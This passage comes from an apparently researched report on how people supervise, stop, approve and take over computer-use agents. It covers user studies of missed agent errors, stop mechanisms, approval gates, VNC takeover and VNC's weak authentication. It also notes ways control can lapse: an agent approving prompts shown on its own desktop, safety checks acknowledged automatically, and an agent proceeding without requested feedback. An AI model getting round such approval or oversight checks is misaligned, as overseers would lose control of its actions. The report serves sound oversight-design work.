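The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two people noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for the residents' price, but the agent failed to provide it. Another participant saw that the agent was "not on the official website,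 which kinda defeats the point", but trusted it anyway.

The researchers had people run three tasks at once to encourage multitasking, so the study doesn't show how well someone would supervise one agent with no other tasks. But eight of the twelve participants said they would want to leave such an agent running and come back to it, largely because it was so slow. Outside a laboratory, then, people may rarely give a single agent their full attention.

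People who do watch an agent have a lot to follow, and they look away from the screen whenever they read the list of actions beside it. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), seven participants had trouble keeping up with the web page and the agent's messages at the same time. One of them mistook text from the page's accessibility tree for the agent's reasoning and gave a wrong account of what the agent had done.

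*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger live experiment, in which 48 people used four oversight strategies on the web. The agent took fewer problematic actions under strategies based on a plan, but the strategies made less difference to whether people managed to correct such an action once it was visible. Participants' comments suggested that, besides having the controls, people had to recognise when a risky moment needed their judgement. If that is right, a supervisor may prevent more harm by briefly reading the plan beforehand than by watching the screen for much longer.

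### Supervising an agent on video

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how people supervise a web agent on sites with "dark patterns", which are designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. The researchers built 16 websites, each with one dark pattern, and recruited 22 people without telling them what the study was about. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised Operator, OpenAI's web agent, on the other eight.

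Participants watched a recording of Operator at work, with its written plan alongside. They could pause the video, let it continue to signal approval, or skip the task to signal disagreement. Being able to pause made supervision easier than it would be over VNC, where pausing the picture doesn't pause the agent. However, participants couldn't take the mouse and fix anything.

Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. The paper's text describes an improvement on 14 designs, but its figures show improvement on only ten. Results stayed at 100% on four others and fell on two. Each percentage for a single design comes from about 11 people.

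| Design | Avoided, person alone | Avoided, person supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Settings that share data unless changed | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded choices | 46% | 82% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised as irrelevant | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that looks compulsory but isn't | 40% | 25% |
| The other 11 designs, on average | 90% | 98% |

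The table lists five designs separately because Operator stopped to ask the user about them in an earlier test without a supervisor, while it avoided the other 11 by itself. Supervisors could do well on those 11 by letting the agent carry on, so the 98% partly reflects Operator's own performance. On the five where the agent left the decision to a person, supervisors avoided the manipulation only 54% of the time on average, though this was still well above the 33% they managed alone.

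Supervisors often avoided a trap without noticing it. Many stopped the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. Stopping at anything unexpected is sensible for someone who can't follow everything, but it would also interrupt a good deal of harmless work.

People were slightly less aware of the manipulation when supervising, answering "no" 66% of the time when asked if they had noticed anything of the kind, compared with 59% after working alone. Tang and colleagues call this "attentional tunneling", meaning that supervisors watched what the agent was doing and little else, instead of looking around the page as people shopping alone do. After the agent had picked a product, one participant remarked, "I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the plan and the video and often missing actions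 as they did so, and 13 said they had to guess why the agent had made its choices.

### Checking finished work

The other two Microsoft studies removed time pressure by asking people to check answers that Magentic-UI had already produced. In the second study, 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged answers using three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A "citation" display linked phrases in a written explanation to screenshots. A "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. The full trace was always available too.

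| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The flowchart encouraged this, because an agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price at one of them. A supervisor watching a live view similarly sees a plausible sequence of pages, and the error may be in one line of one page.

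These percentages are only a rough guide. Each figure for wrong answers comes from 23 judgements. Each display also had its own tasks, so the specification may have had the easier ones. People took over two minutes longer with the specification.

In the third study, the researchers built the specification into Magentic-UI's trace and compared this version with the ordinary interface. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong. They had a soft limit of five minutes per answer and could use a web browser freely.

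| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when an error was found | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when an error was missed (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts in the first two rows follow from the published percentages. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, entirely because people rejected two fewer correct answers. With the new interface, people found errors 41 seconds faster but found no more of them, and they were more confident when they missed one. The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers made the annotations by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick.

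With 12 people, these effects are uncertain. The plausible range for the gain in speed includes no gain, and the range for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero. All the participants worked in technology and had used agents before. The second study used GPT-4o and the third GPT-5, both well behind the models of late 2026. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, but these results give no reason to expect that people will spot the remaining ones more easily.

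A newer and larger experiment found much the same problem with code. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to write short Python programs with an agent. In some tasks, the agent's code had a "silent" defect that the automatic checks missed. People fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects, even though the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

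Few of these people had been lazy. In 65 of the 71 cases they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often it was the wrong check. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, while a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers followed all 71 cases through the steps needed to find and fix a defect:

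1. In 40 cases, people tested something relevant to the task's requirements.
2. In 35 of those, the test produced evidence of the defect.
3. In 30, they understood what the evidence meant.
4. In 26, they fixed the defect. Two more fixes came by other routes.

The largest loss comes at the first step, where people failed to think of what might be wrong, and a better picture of the screen doesn't help with that. In the hotel example, a supervisor might watch the agent cancel a booking and see the list get shorter without wondering whether the agent had cancelled the duplicate or the original.

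An observer also can't easily tell whether someone is checking properly. People who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for people who didn't fix it, probably because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements gave no reliable sign of who was checking properly. An employer who judged supervisors by their mouse and keyboard activity could easily reward those who miss defects.

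### Why attention drifts

Researchers studied these problems in other automated systems long before AI agents. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets and the less the operator knows about its current state. This leaves the operator least prepared to step in when doing so matters most. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this idea to agents.

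Operators can miss an agent's errors through loss of vigilance or through complacency. Vigilance drops because people supervise less well when all they do is monitor, according to *Task-State Governance* (2026), a proposal for making desktop agents easier to check and correct. Complacency means that people check less because the system is usually right. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write and defend software, cites the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that complacency affects experts as well as novices and resists training. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises the mechanism as reduced attention to whatever the automation is handling.

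Software practitioners studied in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they tended to supervise an agent less as their confidence in it grew. How closely they watched depended too on the risk, the complexity of the task and the time they had.

Stepping back is partly a reasonable response to the odds. Suppose an agent gets 8 of every 100 tasks wrong, roughly GPT-6 Astra's rate on OSWorld, and a person checks all 100 as people did with the new interface in the third Microsoft study. They averaged 221 seconds per answer, so the checking would take

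100 × 221 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 6.1 hours.

At their rate of 13 in 24, the person would find

8 × 13 ÷ 24 ≈ 4.3 errors.

Checking cuts the failures from eight to fewer than four, which is well worthwhile if the tasks are payments. But finding each error takes about 85 minutes of checking, and 92 of the 100 results are fine. The estimate also probably overstates how many errors people would catch. Half the answers in the study were wrong, so its participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent has just succeeded 20 times in a row.

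Dissanayake and colleagues found signs that people's suspicion fades quickly after an agent fails. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If a single success were enough to undo the effect of a failure, that would be a serious problem for live supervision.

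Complacency and lapses in vigilance can't explain every missed error, though. The Microsoft and dark-pattern sessions lasted about an hour, and many participants missed errors while looking for them. Older research on automation accounts well for the developers who didn't watch and the Magentic-UI users who trusted the log, but less well for someone who spends four minutes on a wrong answer and accepts it because every step looked sensible. None of these experiments tested a person watching a remote desktop for a whole shift, where boredom would probably matter much more.

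Some evidence also suggests that people can improve. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants the results of their first three tasks before they started the other three. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%, mainly because they recognised more of them. Their confidence hardly changed. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the interface. It also may not last, since participants now had reason to suspect a trap. Still, the result suggests that supervisors should find out which errors they missed, which they may never do in ordinary work.

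### Where people improve the result

Other experiments find that people and agents do better together than agents alone. CowPilot, a web agent, asks a person for help when it gets stuck, and Tang and colleagues note that this improves its performance. Collaborative Gym is a framework for testing people and agents on shared tasks. According to *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, working together improved results with both real and simulated users, but communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users.

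These results are compatible with the evidence that people are poor at spotting errors, because answering an agent's question is a different task. When an agent is stuck and asks for help, the person needs to know the answer, and often does, but does not need to notice that something is wrong. This was also true of the Magentic-UI user who was asked about living in Washington State. By contrast, an agent that estimates a child's ticket price and carries on looks exactly like an agent that has found the real price.

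Adding a person doesn't guarantee better results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. A person can overrule a correct answer as well as accept a wrong one. In the third Microsoft study, participants overruled a correct answer only twice in 48 chances, so the main weakness there was accepting wrong answers.

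Participants often wanted the agent to consult them. In the first Microsoft study, half wanted more clarifying questions, preferably gathered into one interruption. In the dark-pattern study, people were happy for the agent to fill in their details but wanted to choose the product themselves, and one suggested that it offer its top three choices and wait. People are also good at making such choices, since someone comparing three rubbish bags is likely to notice that one is too small. One of Tang's participants accepted the agent's choice of bags and realised they were too small only after going back to the website.

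It also matters who the person is. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners at Python fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern is plausible. Someone who handles a hotel's bookings every day is more likely to notice that an agent has cancelled the wrong one than someone whose experience is mainly with agents.

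## Stopping the agent and taking over

If a supervisor watching through VNC sees an agent open the wrong hotel booking and move towards "Cancel booking", they can stop it only by intervening in the harness that carries out its actions, the model that chooses them, or the computer on which they take effect. Closing the viewer won't stop the agent, because the agent doesn't depend on it.

### What each kind of stop leaves running

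| What the person does | What stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the viewer | The picture on the person's screen | The model, the harness and every program on the desktop |
| Blocks input at the harness | New clicks, key presses and commands | The model's current turn, and anything that earlier actions started |
| Cancels the model's turn | The choice of further actions | Actions the model has already returned, unless the harness discards them |
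| Freezes the machine | Every program on the agent's computer | The model, and any other computer that has already received a request |

Switching off the supervisor's computer may not stop the agent either. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes a browser on a remote machine that keeps working after the user closes their laptop or turns off their phone. It pauses only when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

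Blocking input at the harness is the most direct way to stop the agent, since every new action has to pass through the harness, but it doesn't stop processes that earlier actions started. If the agent has already clicked "Upload" on a large folder, the browser continues uploading. Scripts can also keep running. In one of OpenAI's examples, the harness sends each script to a separate service and waits up to 30 seconds for a reply. OpenAI warns that this limit affects only how long the harness waits. A script that downloads 60 invoices could still be running after the harness stops waiting, so the service that runs the script needs its own way to end it.

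An agent can keep acting after a person cancels the model's turn. OpenAI explains that when its system marks a batch of actions as "completed", the model has finished writing the batch, but the harness still has to carry it out. Pressing "Cancel" at that moment prevents the next batch, but the current one will still run unless the harness discards it.

Docker, the container software in OpenAI's recipes, can freeze every process in a container and resume them later, which leaves a half-filled form in place for someone to inspect. But a VNC server inside the container freezes too, so the viewer keeps showing the last picture it received. Freezing also doesn't stop a payment request that a bank has already received. The last command in OpenAI's desktop example removes the agent's machine and the viewer together, so no one can then check the screen to see how far the agent got.

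For most errors, the person should block the harness and then cancel the model's turn. Freezing the machine is worth the trouble when something already running on it has to stop.

A stop can also come while the agent is holding down a key or dragging a file. OpenAI's sample code releases the keys and the mouse button even if the action fails. If someone kills the harness outright, that clean-up never runs, and the desktop may behave as if Ctrl were still down, so a supervisor who types "w" could close the browser tab.

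#### A stop key

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can control the user's own Mac. Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI* explains that the user can press Esc in any program to abort the current action. Claude Code intercepts the key press before it reaches the program on the screen. Otherwise, it might dismiss a dialog box, which malicious text on a page could try to exploit.

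A VNC viewer sends Esc as an ordinary key press, and the server delivers it to whichever program has keyboard focus. A supervisor who presses Esc to stop the agent might therefore close a menu while the agent keeps running. A stop button for a remote agent has to sit outside the relayed screen and connect to the harness.

The PyAutoGUI input library has a fail-safe that raises an error if the pointer is in a corner of the screen when a command runs. OpenAI tells developers to leave it on. A supervisor whose viewer accepts input could stop a runaway script by moving the pointer into a corner, provided the script doesn't move it away first. This works only for input that goes through PyAutoGUI.

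### How many actions run before the stop arrives

Even a good stop button takes time to work. Assume that the picture reaches the supervisor after 80 milliseconds, that the supervisor reacts in 250 and that the stop signal takes 30 to reach the harness. The total delay is

80 + 250 + 30 = 360 milliseconds.

If the agent is partway through a batch and performs an action every 50 milliseconds, the number of further actions is

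360 ÷ 50 = 7.2.

The agent runs seven more actions before the stop arrives. Even if the connection added no delay, it would still run about five, because most of the delay comes from the person.

Few batches are that long. In the OSWorld tests described earlier, GPT-6 Astra averaged three or four actions per batch. At this speed, a batch of four ends 150 milliseconds after its first action, before the supervisor has reacted, so in practice a person can stop the agent between batches but not during one. Seven or more extra actions are likely only with a script or an unusually long batch.

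A supervisor who reacts at once has enough time between batches to stop the agent before it does anything else. Steel, a company that supplies browsers for agents, estimates in its guide *Drive a browser with OpenAI Computer Use* that a simple browsing task takes 60 to 120 seconds and 15 to 40 turns. If the longer tasks are also the ones with more turns, each turn takes three or four seconds, roughly ten times the delay above.

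But 250 milliseconds is only the time a person needs to press a key when a light comes on. A person checking whether the agent has opened the booking for 14 May instead of 15 May must read the date, remember the right one and decide that the difference matters. If this takes three seconds, the delay becomes 3.11 seconds, enough for 62 actions at the faster speed or about one more turn at Steel's. Harder errors take much longer. People in the last of the Microsoft studies needed about four minutes, on average, to find an error in a finished answer. At four seconds per turn, an agent would take another 60 turns in that time.

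Stopping the agent, however quickly, also can't undo an action it has already taken. If the agent mistakenly clicked "Yes" in the cancellation box, the hotel may already have released the room. Irreversible actions therefore need an approval gate, where the harness holds each action until a person approves it. The supervisor can then take as long as needed to decide while the agent waits.

### Which actions need approval

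OpenAI sorts risky actions into three levels, according to how closely the user has to be involved.

| Level | What the user does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-off | Takes over and performs the step | The last step of changing a password; getting past a browser's security warning or a paywall |
| Confirmation at the time | Approves the action immediately before it happens | Deleting data, sending a message, making a payment, installing downloaded software, changing who can access an account |
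| Prior approval | Allows the action in the original request | Logging in to a site the user named; uploading, moving or renaming files; accepting a website's "are you sure?" warning |

If the original request doesn't clearly allow something in the last row, the agent has to ask just before doing it.

The agent needs the user's confirmation at the time it cancels a hotel booking, because it is submitting something to a third party on the user's behalf. It doesn't need to ask again when the hotel's own "Are you sure?" box appears if the user's request covered that step.

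The levels only roughly follow how hard an action is to reverse. Unsubscribing from notifications is usually easy to undo, yet it requires confirmation every time. Uploading a file needs only prior approval, although nobody can take the file back once someone else has copied it. A developer should probably start from this list and move actions between levels to suit the job.

OpenAI counts typing private information, such as a passport number, into a web form as sending it, because the page can transmit text as soon as it appears in the box. The agent must therefore ask before it starts typing, rather than waiting until "Submit".

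Otherwise, OpenAI advises against asking for approval early. In its older guide, the safest default is for the agent to do all the safe work it can and pause only when the next action would create a risk outside the session. The user then sees a completed form with the real date and price instead of a plan that may change. The request for approval should explain the action, its risk and how the agent will use any data. It can cover several risky actions if they are all about to happen, but not vague future steps.

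#### Finding the risky action

In a batch that enters a name, picks a date and clicks "Submit", the harness can run the first two actions but hold the final click. The model's request doesn't identify a click at those coordinates as a submission, so the harness has to determine this itself. OpenAI's parcel example does so by looking up the position of the permitted control on the page. It repeats the lookup after the action is approved, because the control may have moved in the meantime.

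Scripts are harder to check, since one script can perform many actions. OpenAI tells developers to put the checks inside the functions that a script has to call. For example, a function that sends email could require the user's approval every time a script calls it. OpenAI's own sample code is cruder. It prints each script and runs it only if the user types "yes", so the user has to work out from the code what will happen.

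The approval must also come from somewhere the agent can't reach. If the approval prompt appears on the desktop the agent controls, the agent can click "Approve" itself. OpenAI therefore prevents Codex from operating terminal programs or Codex itself through the screen, and from approving a Mac's security and privacy prompts.

ChatGPT Wallet, a newer product, lets OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, make purchases with the user's approval. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, selects a card and approves the purchase with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint. An agent that can only click and type can't pass that check. OpenAI expects to let users delegate more over time, so it may not keep requiring the check for every purchase.

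Some checks meant to pause the agent can be passed without a person's approval. OpenAI's system can return a "safety check" that the harness must acknowledge before the agent continues, but Steel's sample program acknowledges these automatically unless the developer changes a setting. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, that product could in some cases proceed even if the user didn't provide the feedback it had requested. That may be fine for a question about the colour of a chart, but a payment check that the agent can pass without an answer doesn't protect a user who has left the room.

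#### The cost of asking

If every question takes the user ten seconds, asking before every action soon becomes absurd. GPT-6 Astra averaged 194 actions and about 15 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0. Approving each one would add

194 × 10 = 1,940 seconds,

or about 32 minutes, which roughly triples the length of the task. Asking about two risky actions would add 20 seconds. Someone who has just approved 190 harmless clicks is also unlikely to read the next request carefully, for the same reasons that people check less when a system is usually right.

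Operator, OpenAI's early web agent, asked users to confirm critical actions, according to OpenAI's *Operator System Card*. It also handed control back whenever it got stuck or needed a password. Futurism quotes a user who found it "simply too slow" and was also annoyed that it hadn't asked for help when it clearly needed some.

OpenAI has tried to reduce interruptions in Codex by having a second model review some of the requests to act outside its permitted environment. OpenAI says this "auto-review" is meant to block serious harm, such as deleting data or exposing passwords, but to allow risky actions that the user explicitly requested. If it refuses an action, it gives Codex a reason, so that Codex can look for a safer method without asking the user. The user sees fewer prompts, but no human has looked at the actions that pass. OpenAI also found that more powerful models were better at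 judging both the risk and the user's intention, so a cheaper, less powerful reviewer is less accurate.

Access to websites works similarly in ChatGPT's cloud browser. The user can review every new site, let ChatGPT check the address and ask only if it looks unsafe, or allow all sites, which OpenAI doesn't recommend. Even with all sites allowed, ChatGPT is supposed to ask in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment.

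#### Watch mode

On a webmail site, nearly every click could expose something private or send something embarrassing, so asking the user about each one is impractical. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent*, which covers a product since withdrawn, describes a "watch mode" that required the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. A product can enforce this supervision by pausing the agent when the user becomes inactive or switches to another page.

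This at least prevents the user from leaving while the agent reads their email. However, the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues suggested that activity is a poor measure of attention. A watch mode that relies on the mouse and keyboard could interrupt a supervisor who is reading closely, and let the agent continue for one who is idly moving the pointer. In its instructions for the cloud browser, which took over the same kind of work, OpenAI doesn't mention a watch mode. It tells users to follow progress in the conversation and answer requests for confirmation.

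### Two sets of hands on one desktop

Sometimes a person wants to do the next step themselves. VNC appears to have a feature for this, the shared flag, which is a single byte that a viewer sends when it connects. As Richardson and Levine define it, if the flag is zero, the server should give that viewer exclusive access by disconnecting all the others. If it is any other value, the server should leave them connected.

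If the agent is itself a VNC client, as in OpenAI's Universe, a supervisor can take over by connecting with the shared flag set to zero. This disconnects the agent, which can no longer see the screen or send input. The method is crude because it also disconnects any colleague who is watching. If the harness automatically reconnects with its own flag set to zero, it disconnects the supervisor, and the two may keep disconnecting each other.

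The flag has no effect on an agent whose harness creates input inside the machine, which is the more common design. Disconnecting every viewer doesn't stop that agent and leaves nobody watching it.

When the shared flag is set to one, every viewer's input reaches the same desktop, and RFB has no rule for choosing between them. The mildest result is garbled text. RFB also treats Ctrl and Alt as changing the meaning of other keys, which a different viewer may be pressing. If the supervisor holds Ctrl to copy a line while the agent types a word containing "w", the browser may receive Ctrl+W and close the tab.

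Conflicting mouse input can cause worse errors. Suppose the agent is dragging a file to a folder when the supervisor's pointer passes over the recycle bin. The supervisor's viewer sends a message giving that position with no buttons pressed, which is also how RFB reports the release of a button. A server that combines the two streams may then drop the file in the bin. It could avoid this by letting a viewer that presses a button keep control of the pointer until it releases the button, but the protocol doesn't require servers to do so.

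#### Holding one party back

The system therefore needs a way to determine whose input counts. A read-only view blocks the viewer's input but not the agent's. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, rents out browsers that agents can control and lets users create a link that shows a session without accepting input. According to Cloudflare's *Live View*, this restriction applies only to that connection, so scripts and other connections can still control the browser. The link is useful for someone who only wants to watch, because it prevents accidental input.

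Claude Code uses a lock to prevent two agents from controlling the screen at the same time. A session takes the lock when it first controls the screen and keeps it until the session exits, even after the task has finished or the user has pressed Esc. If another session tries to control the screen, it gets an error identifying the session that holds the lock. The lock doesn't apply to the user's own keyboard and mouse, which is why Esc is needed. Claude Code also hides other programs while it works to reduce mistaken clicks.

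The user and the agent can also avoid collisions by working separately. OpenAI suggests that someone who wants to keep browsing while Codex works should ask it to use a different browser. This isn't a takeover, because if Codex starts doing the wrong thing in its own browser, the user still has to stop it before correcting the page.

### Takeover in ChatGPT, Cloudflare and Codex

#### ChatGPT

The former ChatGPT agent paused when it reached a login page and asked the user to take control of its browser. While the user had control, OpenAI didn't capture screenshots, so the model never saw the password. After the user returned control, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped. This didn't always work, and the agent might have to restart the run or ask the user to take over again.

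In July 2026, OpenAI introduced a successor, ChatGPT Work, which can operate for hours across the user's programs and files (*ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work*, 2026). Takeover seems to have worked less well at first. In the forum thread *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, one user complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't continue once the site required a login, because it had no way to hand the browser over to them.

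OpenAI added a sign-in form on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. The form sends the username and password straight to the remote browser, and the model doesn't see them. Before the form appears, another model checks the page for signs of phishing. The user can also look at the live website before typing anything.

Full takeover now works through a link. ChatGPT offers one when it gets stuck, and the user can also ask for one at any time, on a phone or a computer. Asking for a link is a slow way to interrupt an agent that is about to make a mistake, since the user has to type a request and wait for the reply. OpenAI says the model can't see what the user types into the sign-in form, but it makes no similar promise for the rest of a takeover. The old rule about screenshots may therefore not apply when someone takes over to enter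 a passport number.

#### Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2026) launched its version in April. At first, a person could step in by opening the live view of any active session. Cloudflare has since added a formal hand-off, which Cloudflare's *Human in the Loop* explains with a script that needs someone to log in to GitHub:

1. The script creates a link to the live view and sends it to a person, perhaps through Slack.
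2. It requests a hand-off, with an instruction such as "Please log in", and waits.
3. The person opens the link, logs in and selects "Done", or selects "Failed" and gives a reason.
4. The script receives the answer and continues or stops.

The script pauses itself while the person is in control, so they don't both try to move the mouse. A developer can use the same steps to get the person's approval, for example by asking them to check a shopping cart and select "Done" only if it's correct.

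In Cloudflare's example, the script waits ten minutes for the person, but the person has to open the link within five. Someone who reads the message after six minutes finds that the link has expired, and the script waits another four minutes even though the person can no longer respond.

This arrangement also relies on the script to start the handover. A supervisor who spots an error that the script hasn't detected can open the live view and start clicking, but nothing in these steps pauses the script. The developer has to build a separate control that lets the supervisor pause it unprompted.

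#### Codex on a locked Mac

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026) list "remote locked use" among the Codex features added on 21 May. The feature let a user send Codex a task from a phone and have it operate programs on a Mac at home, even when the Mac was locked. According to OpenAI, Codex temporarily unlocked the Mac and covered every display while it worked. If it detected input from the Mac's own keyboard or pointer, it locked the Mac and couldn't unlock it again until the user had unlocked it manually.

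MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026) shows the covered screen with the message "Codex is Using Your Mac" and a prompt to press any key or click. Anyone in the room could therefore interrupt the work, but nobody could see it or take control without unlocking the Mac. This is sensible when the owner's email is open, because it keeps a passer-by from reading the messages and makes the way to stop the agent hard to miss.

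The person who presses the key doesn't find out whether Codex was, for example, reading a web page or halfway through a form. Locking the Mac again also removes Codex's access to programs on the screen, but it doesn't necessarily cancel the task. Shell commands and file edits have their own permissions and don't need the screen, so an owner who wants everything to stop should also cancel the task from the phone.

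### Giving control back

Ending a takeover requires at least as much care as starting one. For example, a hotel's website might list a guest's duplicate booking in the top row and the correct one below it. The agent has returned two actions, which are to click "Cancel" in the top row and then click "Yes". Before either action runs, the supervisor takes over and cancels the duplicate by hand. The correct booking then moves into the top row. If the harness now carries out the two actions it was holding, it cancels the guest's only remaining booking.

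A safe return avoids this in several steps:

1. **The person declares that they have finished.** A "Return control" button is better than a timer, which might restart the agent while the person is still reading.
2. **The harness discards the actions it was holding.** It also makes sure that no key or mouse button is still down.
3. **The harness tells the model what ran and what didn't.** OpenAI requires this after a user declines an action, and the same logic applies here. Without it, the model may treat both clicks as done.
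4. **The harness takes a new screenshot.** OpenAI advises sending one whenever the state of the screen is unknown, which it always is after someone else has used the desktop.
5. **The person or the harness adds a note.** In this case, "I cancelled the duplicate; don't cancel anything else" would be enough.
6. **The model makes a new plan.** Any approval from before the takeover should lapse, because the user gave it for a screen that no longer exists.

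The new screenshot can't replace the note, because it shows one booking but not how the other disappeared. The model might infer that its own click worked, which would do little harm here. Or it might infer that it still has a booking to cancel, since that was its task and there is a "Cancel" button in the row where it expected one.

A system that takes no screenshots during the takeover protects the user's password but leaves the model with even less information about what happened. As a compromise, a harness could record which pages the person visited and which buttons they clicked, but not what they typed.

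The login may have changed too. OpenAI notes that the conversation and the computer the model operates have separate states, so continuing the conversation doesn't restore a browser session or a login. If the supervisor restarted the browser, the model's history still describes a signed-in user with a half-completed form, but the new screenshot will probably show a login page. The model should start from that page instead of retrying its last click.

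The person's confirmation can also be wrong. In Cloudflare's formal hand-off example, the script reports a successful login when the person selects "Done" and moves on without checking the page. A supervisor who signs in to a personal account out of habit and selects "Done" would leave the script working in the wrong account. Cloudflare's simpler example has no "Done" button. Its script waits until GitHub's page contains a username, then reads the name. This script may resume before the person has finished, because it responds to the login rather than to a signal from the person, but it can identify which account is open.

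## Access, recording and attribution

Anyone who reaches the live view that a supervisor uses to take over a hotel-booking agent can take over the agent too. A stranger could read guests' details, cancel bookings or use any account the browser is signed in to. They could also shut the supervisor out, since RFB lets one viewer disconnect the others. The agent company rtrvr.ai therefore advises developers to guard VNC as carefully as SSH access to a working server (*Watch and take over a Cloud browser session*, 2026).

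### The VNC password

RFB's basic specification offers two login settings. With "None", anyone who can reach the server gets in. "VNC Authentication" uses a password:

1. The server sends the viewer a challenge of 16 random bytes.
2. The viewer encrypts the challenge with DES, a cipher from the 1970s, using the password as the key.
3. The viewer sends back the 16-byte result.
4. The server does the same calculation and admits the viewer if the results match.

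The password itself never crosses the network, and the challenge changes each time, so an eavesdropper can't simply reuse an old reply. But the viewer uses only the first eight characters of the password. A developer who chooses "hotelbookings2026" gets no more protection than "hotelboo" would give. An eavesdropper who has recorded one challenge and its reply can also test guesses without contacting the server again. At a billion guesses a second, trying every password of eight lowercase letters would take

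26⁸ ÷ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 209 seconds.

Richardson and Levine call this method "cryptographically weak" and say that it isn't meant for untrusted networks.

The password also protects only the login. The basic protocol then sends the screen and input unencrypted, so someone on the network between the two computers could read or alter them. If a supervisor takes over to sign in to a website, each character of the website password travels in its own key message. An eavesdropper could read those messages even if the harness stops taking screenshots to hide the password from the model.

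### Tunnels, links and view-only access

The usual remedy is an SSH tunnel, which Richardson and Levine recommend, as does Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020). The VNC server accepts connections only from its own machine. The supervisor logs in to that machine through SSH, which encrypts the VNC traffic and passes it to the server. An outsider then has to get past SSH before reaching the VNC login. However, the tunnel doesn't block programs running on the machine itself, so any of them, including one the agent has installed, can still connect to the VNC server.

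An SSH login is awkward for a rented browser that exists for ten minutes. rtrvr.ai instead has the viewer and the agent's machine each connect to a relay. Each presents a short-lived signed token that identifies the session, its owner, the expiry time and whether the holder is the viewer or the machine. The relay connects the two only if their tokens have the same session and owner. The VNC server behind the relay has no password, so this setup is safe only if the server can't be reached any other way.

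These tokens distinguish the viewer from the agent's machine, but they don't distinguish a person who may only watch from one who may take over. Both sides must also have the same owner, so a supervisor who isn't the owner would seem to need the owner's account. That would make it harder to work out later which of them clicked.

AWS uses a signed link for its agent browser, according to its *Browser DCV integration*. The service can check that the link is genuine without asking for a password, but anyone who obtains the link gets the same access. ASCII's *Get desktop streaming URL* describes its live view URL as "secret-bearing". If a script posts such a link in a Slack channel, everyone in the channel may be able to take over the session until the link expires. Developers should also check whether expiry disconnects current viewers or only blocks new ones.

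How secure view-only access is depends on which program discards the watcher's input. PPIO, a Chinese cloud company, offers an interactive link and a read-only link to the same agent desktop, and the two differ only in a setting for the noVNC page. This suggests that the page in the watcher's browser ignores clicks that the server would still accept. Ignoring clicks in the browser prevents accidents, but to stop someone who wants to interfere, the VNC server or a relay has to discard the input. Nullspace, which supplies similar desktops, promises that its viewer session enforces the restriction, "not just" the web page.

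Some live views require no login unless the developer enables one. E2B, which rents out desktops for agents, lets developers turn on authentication when they start the stream, but the computer-use example in its guide leaves it out. Without authentication, the only protection against outside access may be the long random name in the desktop's web address.

### Exposed servers

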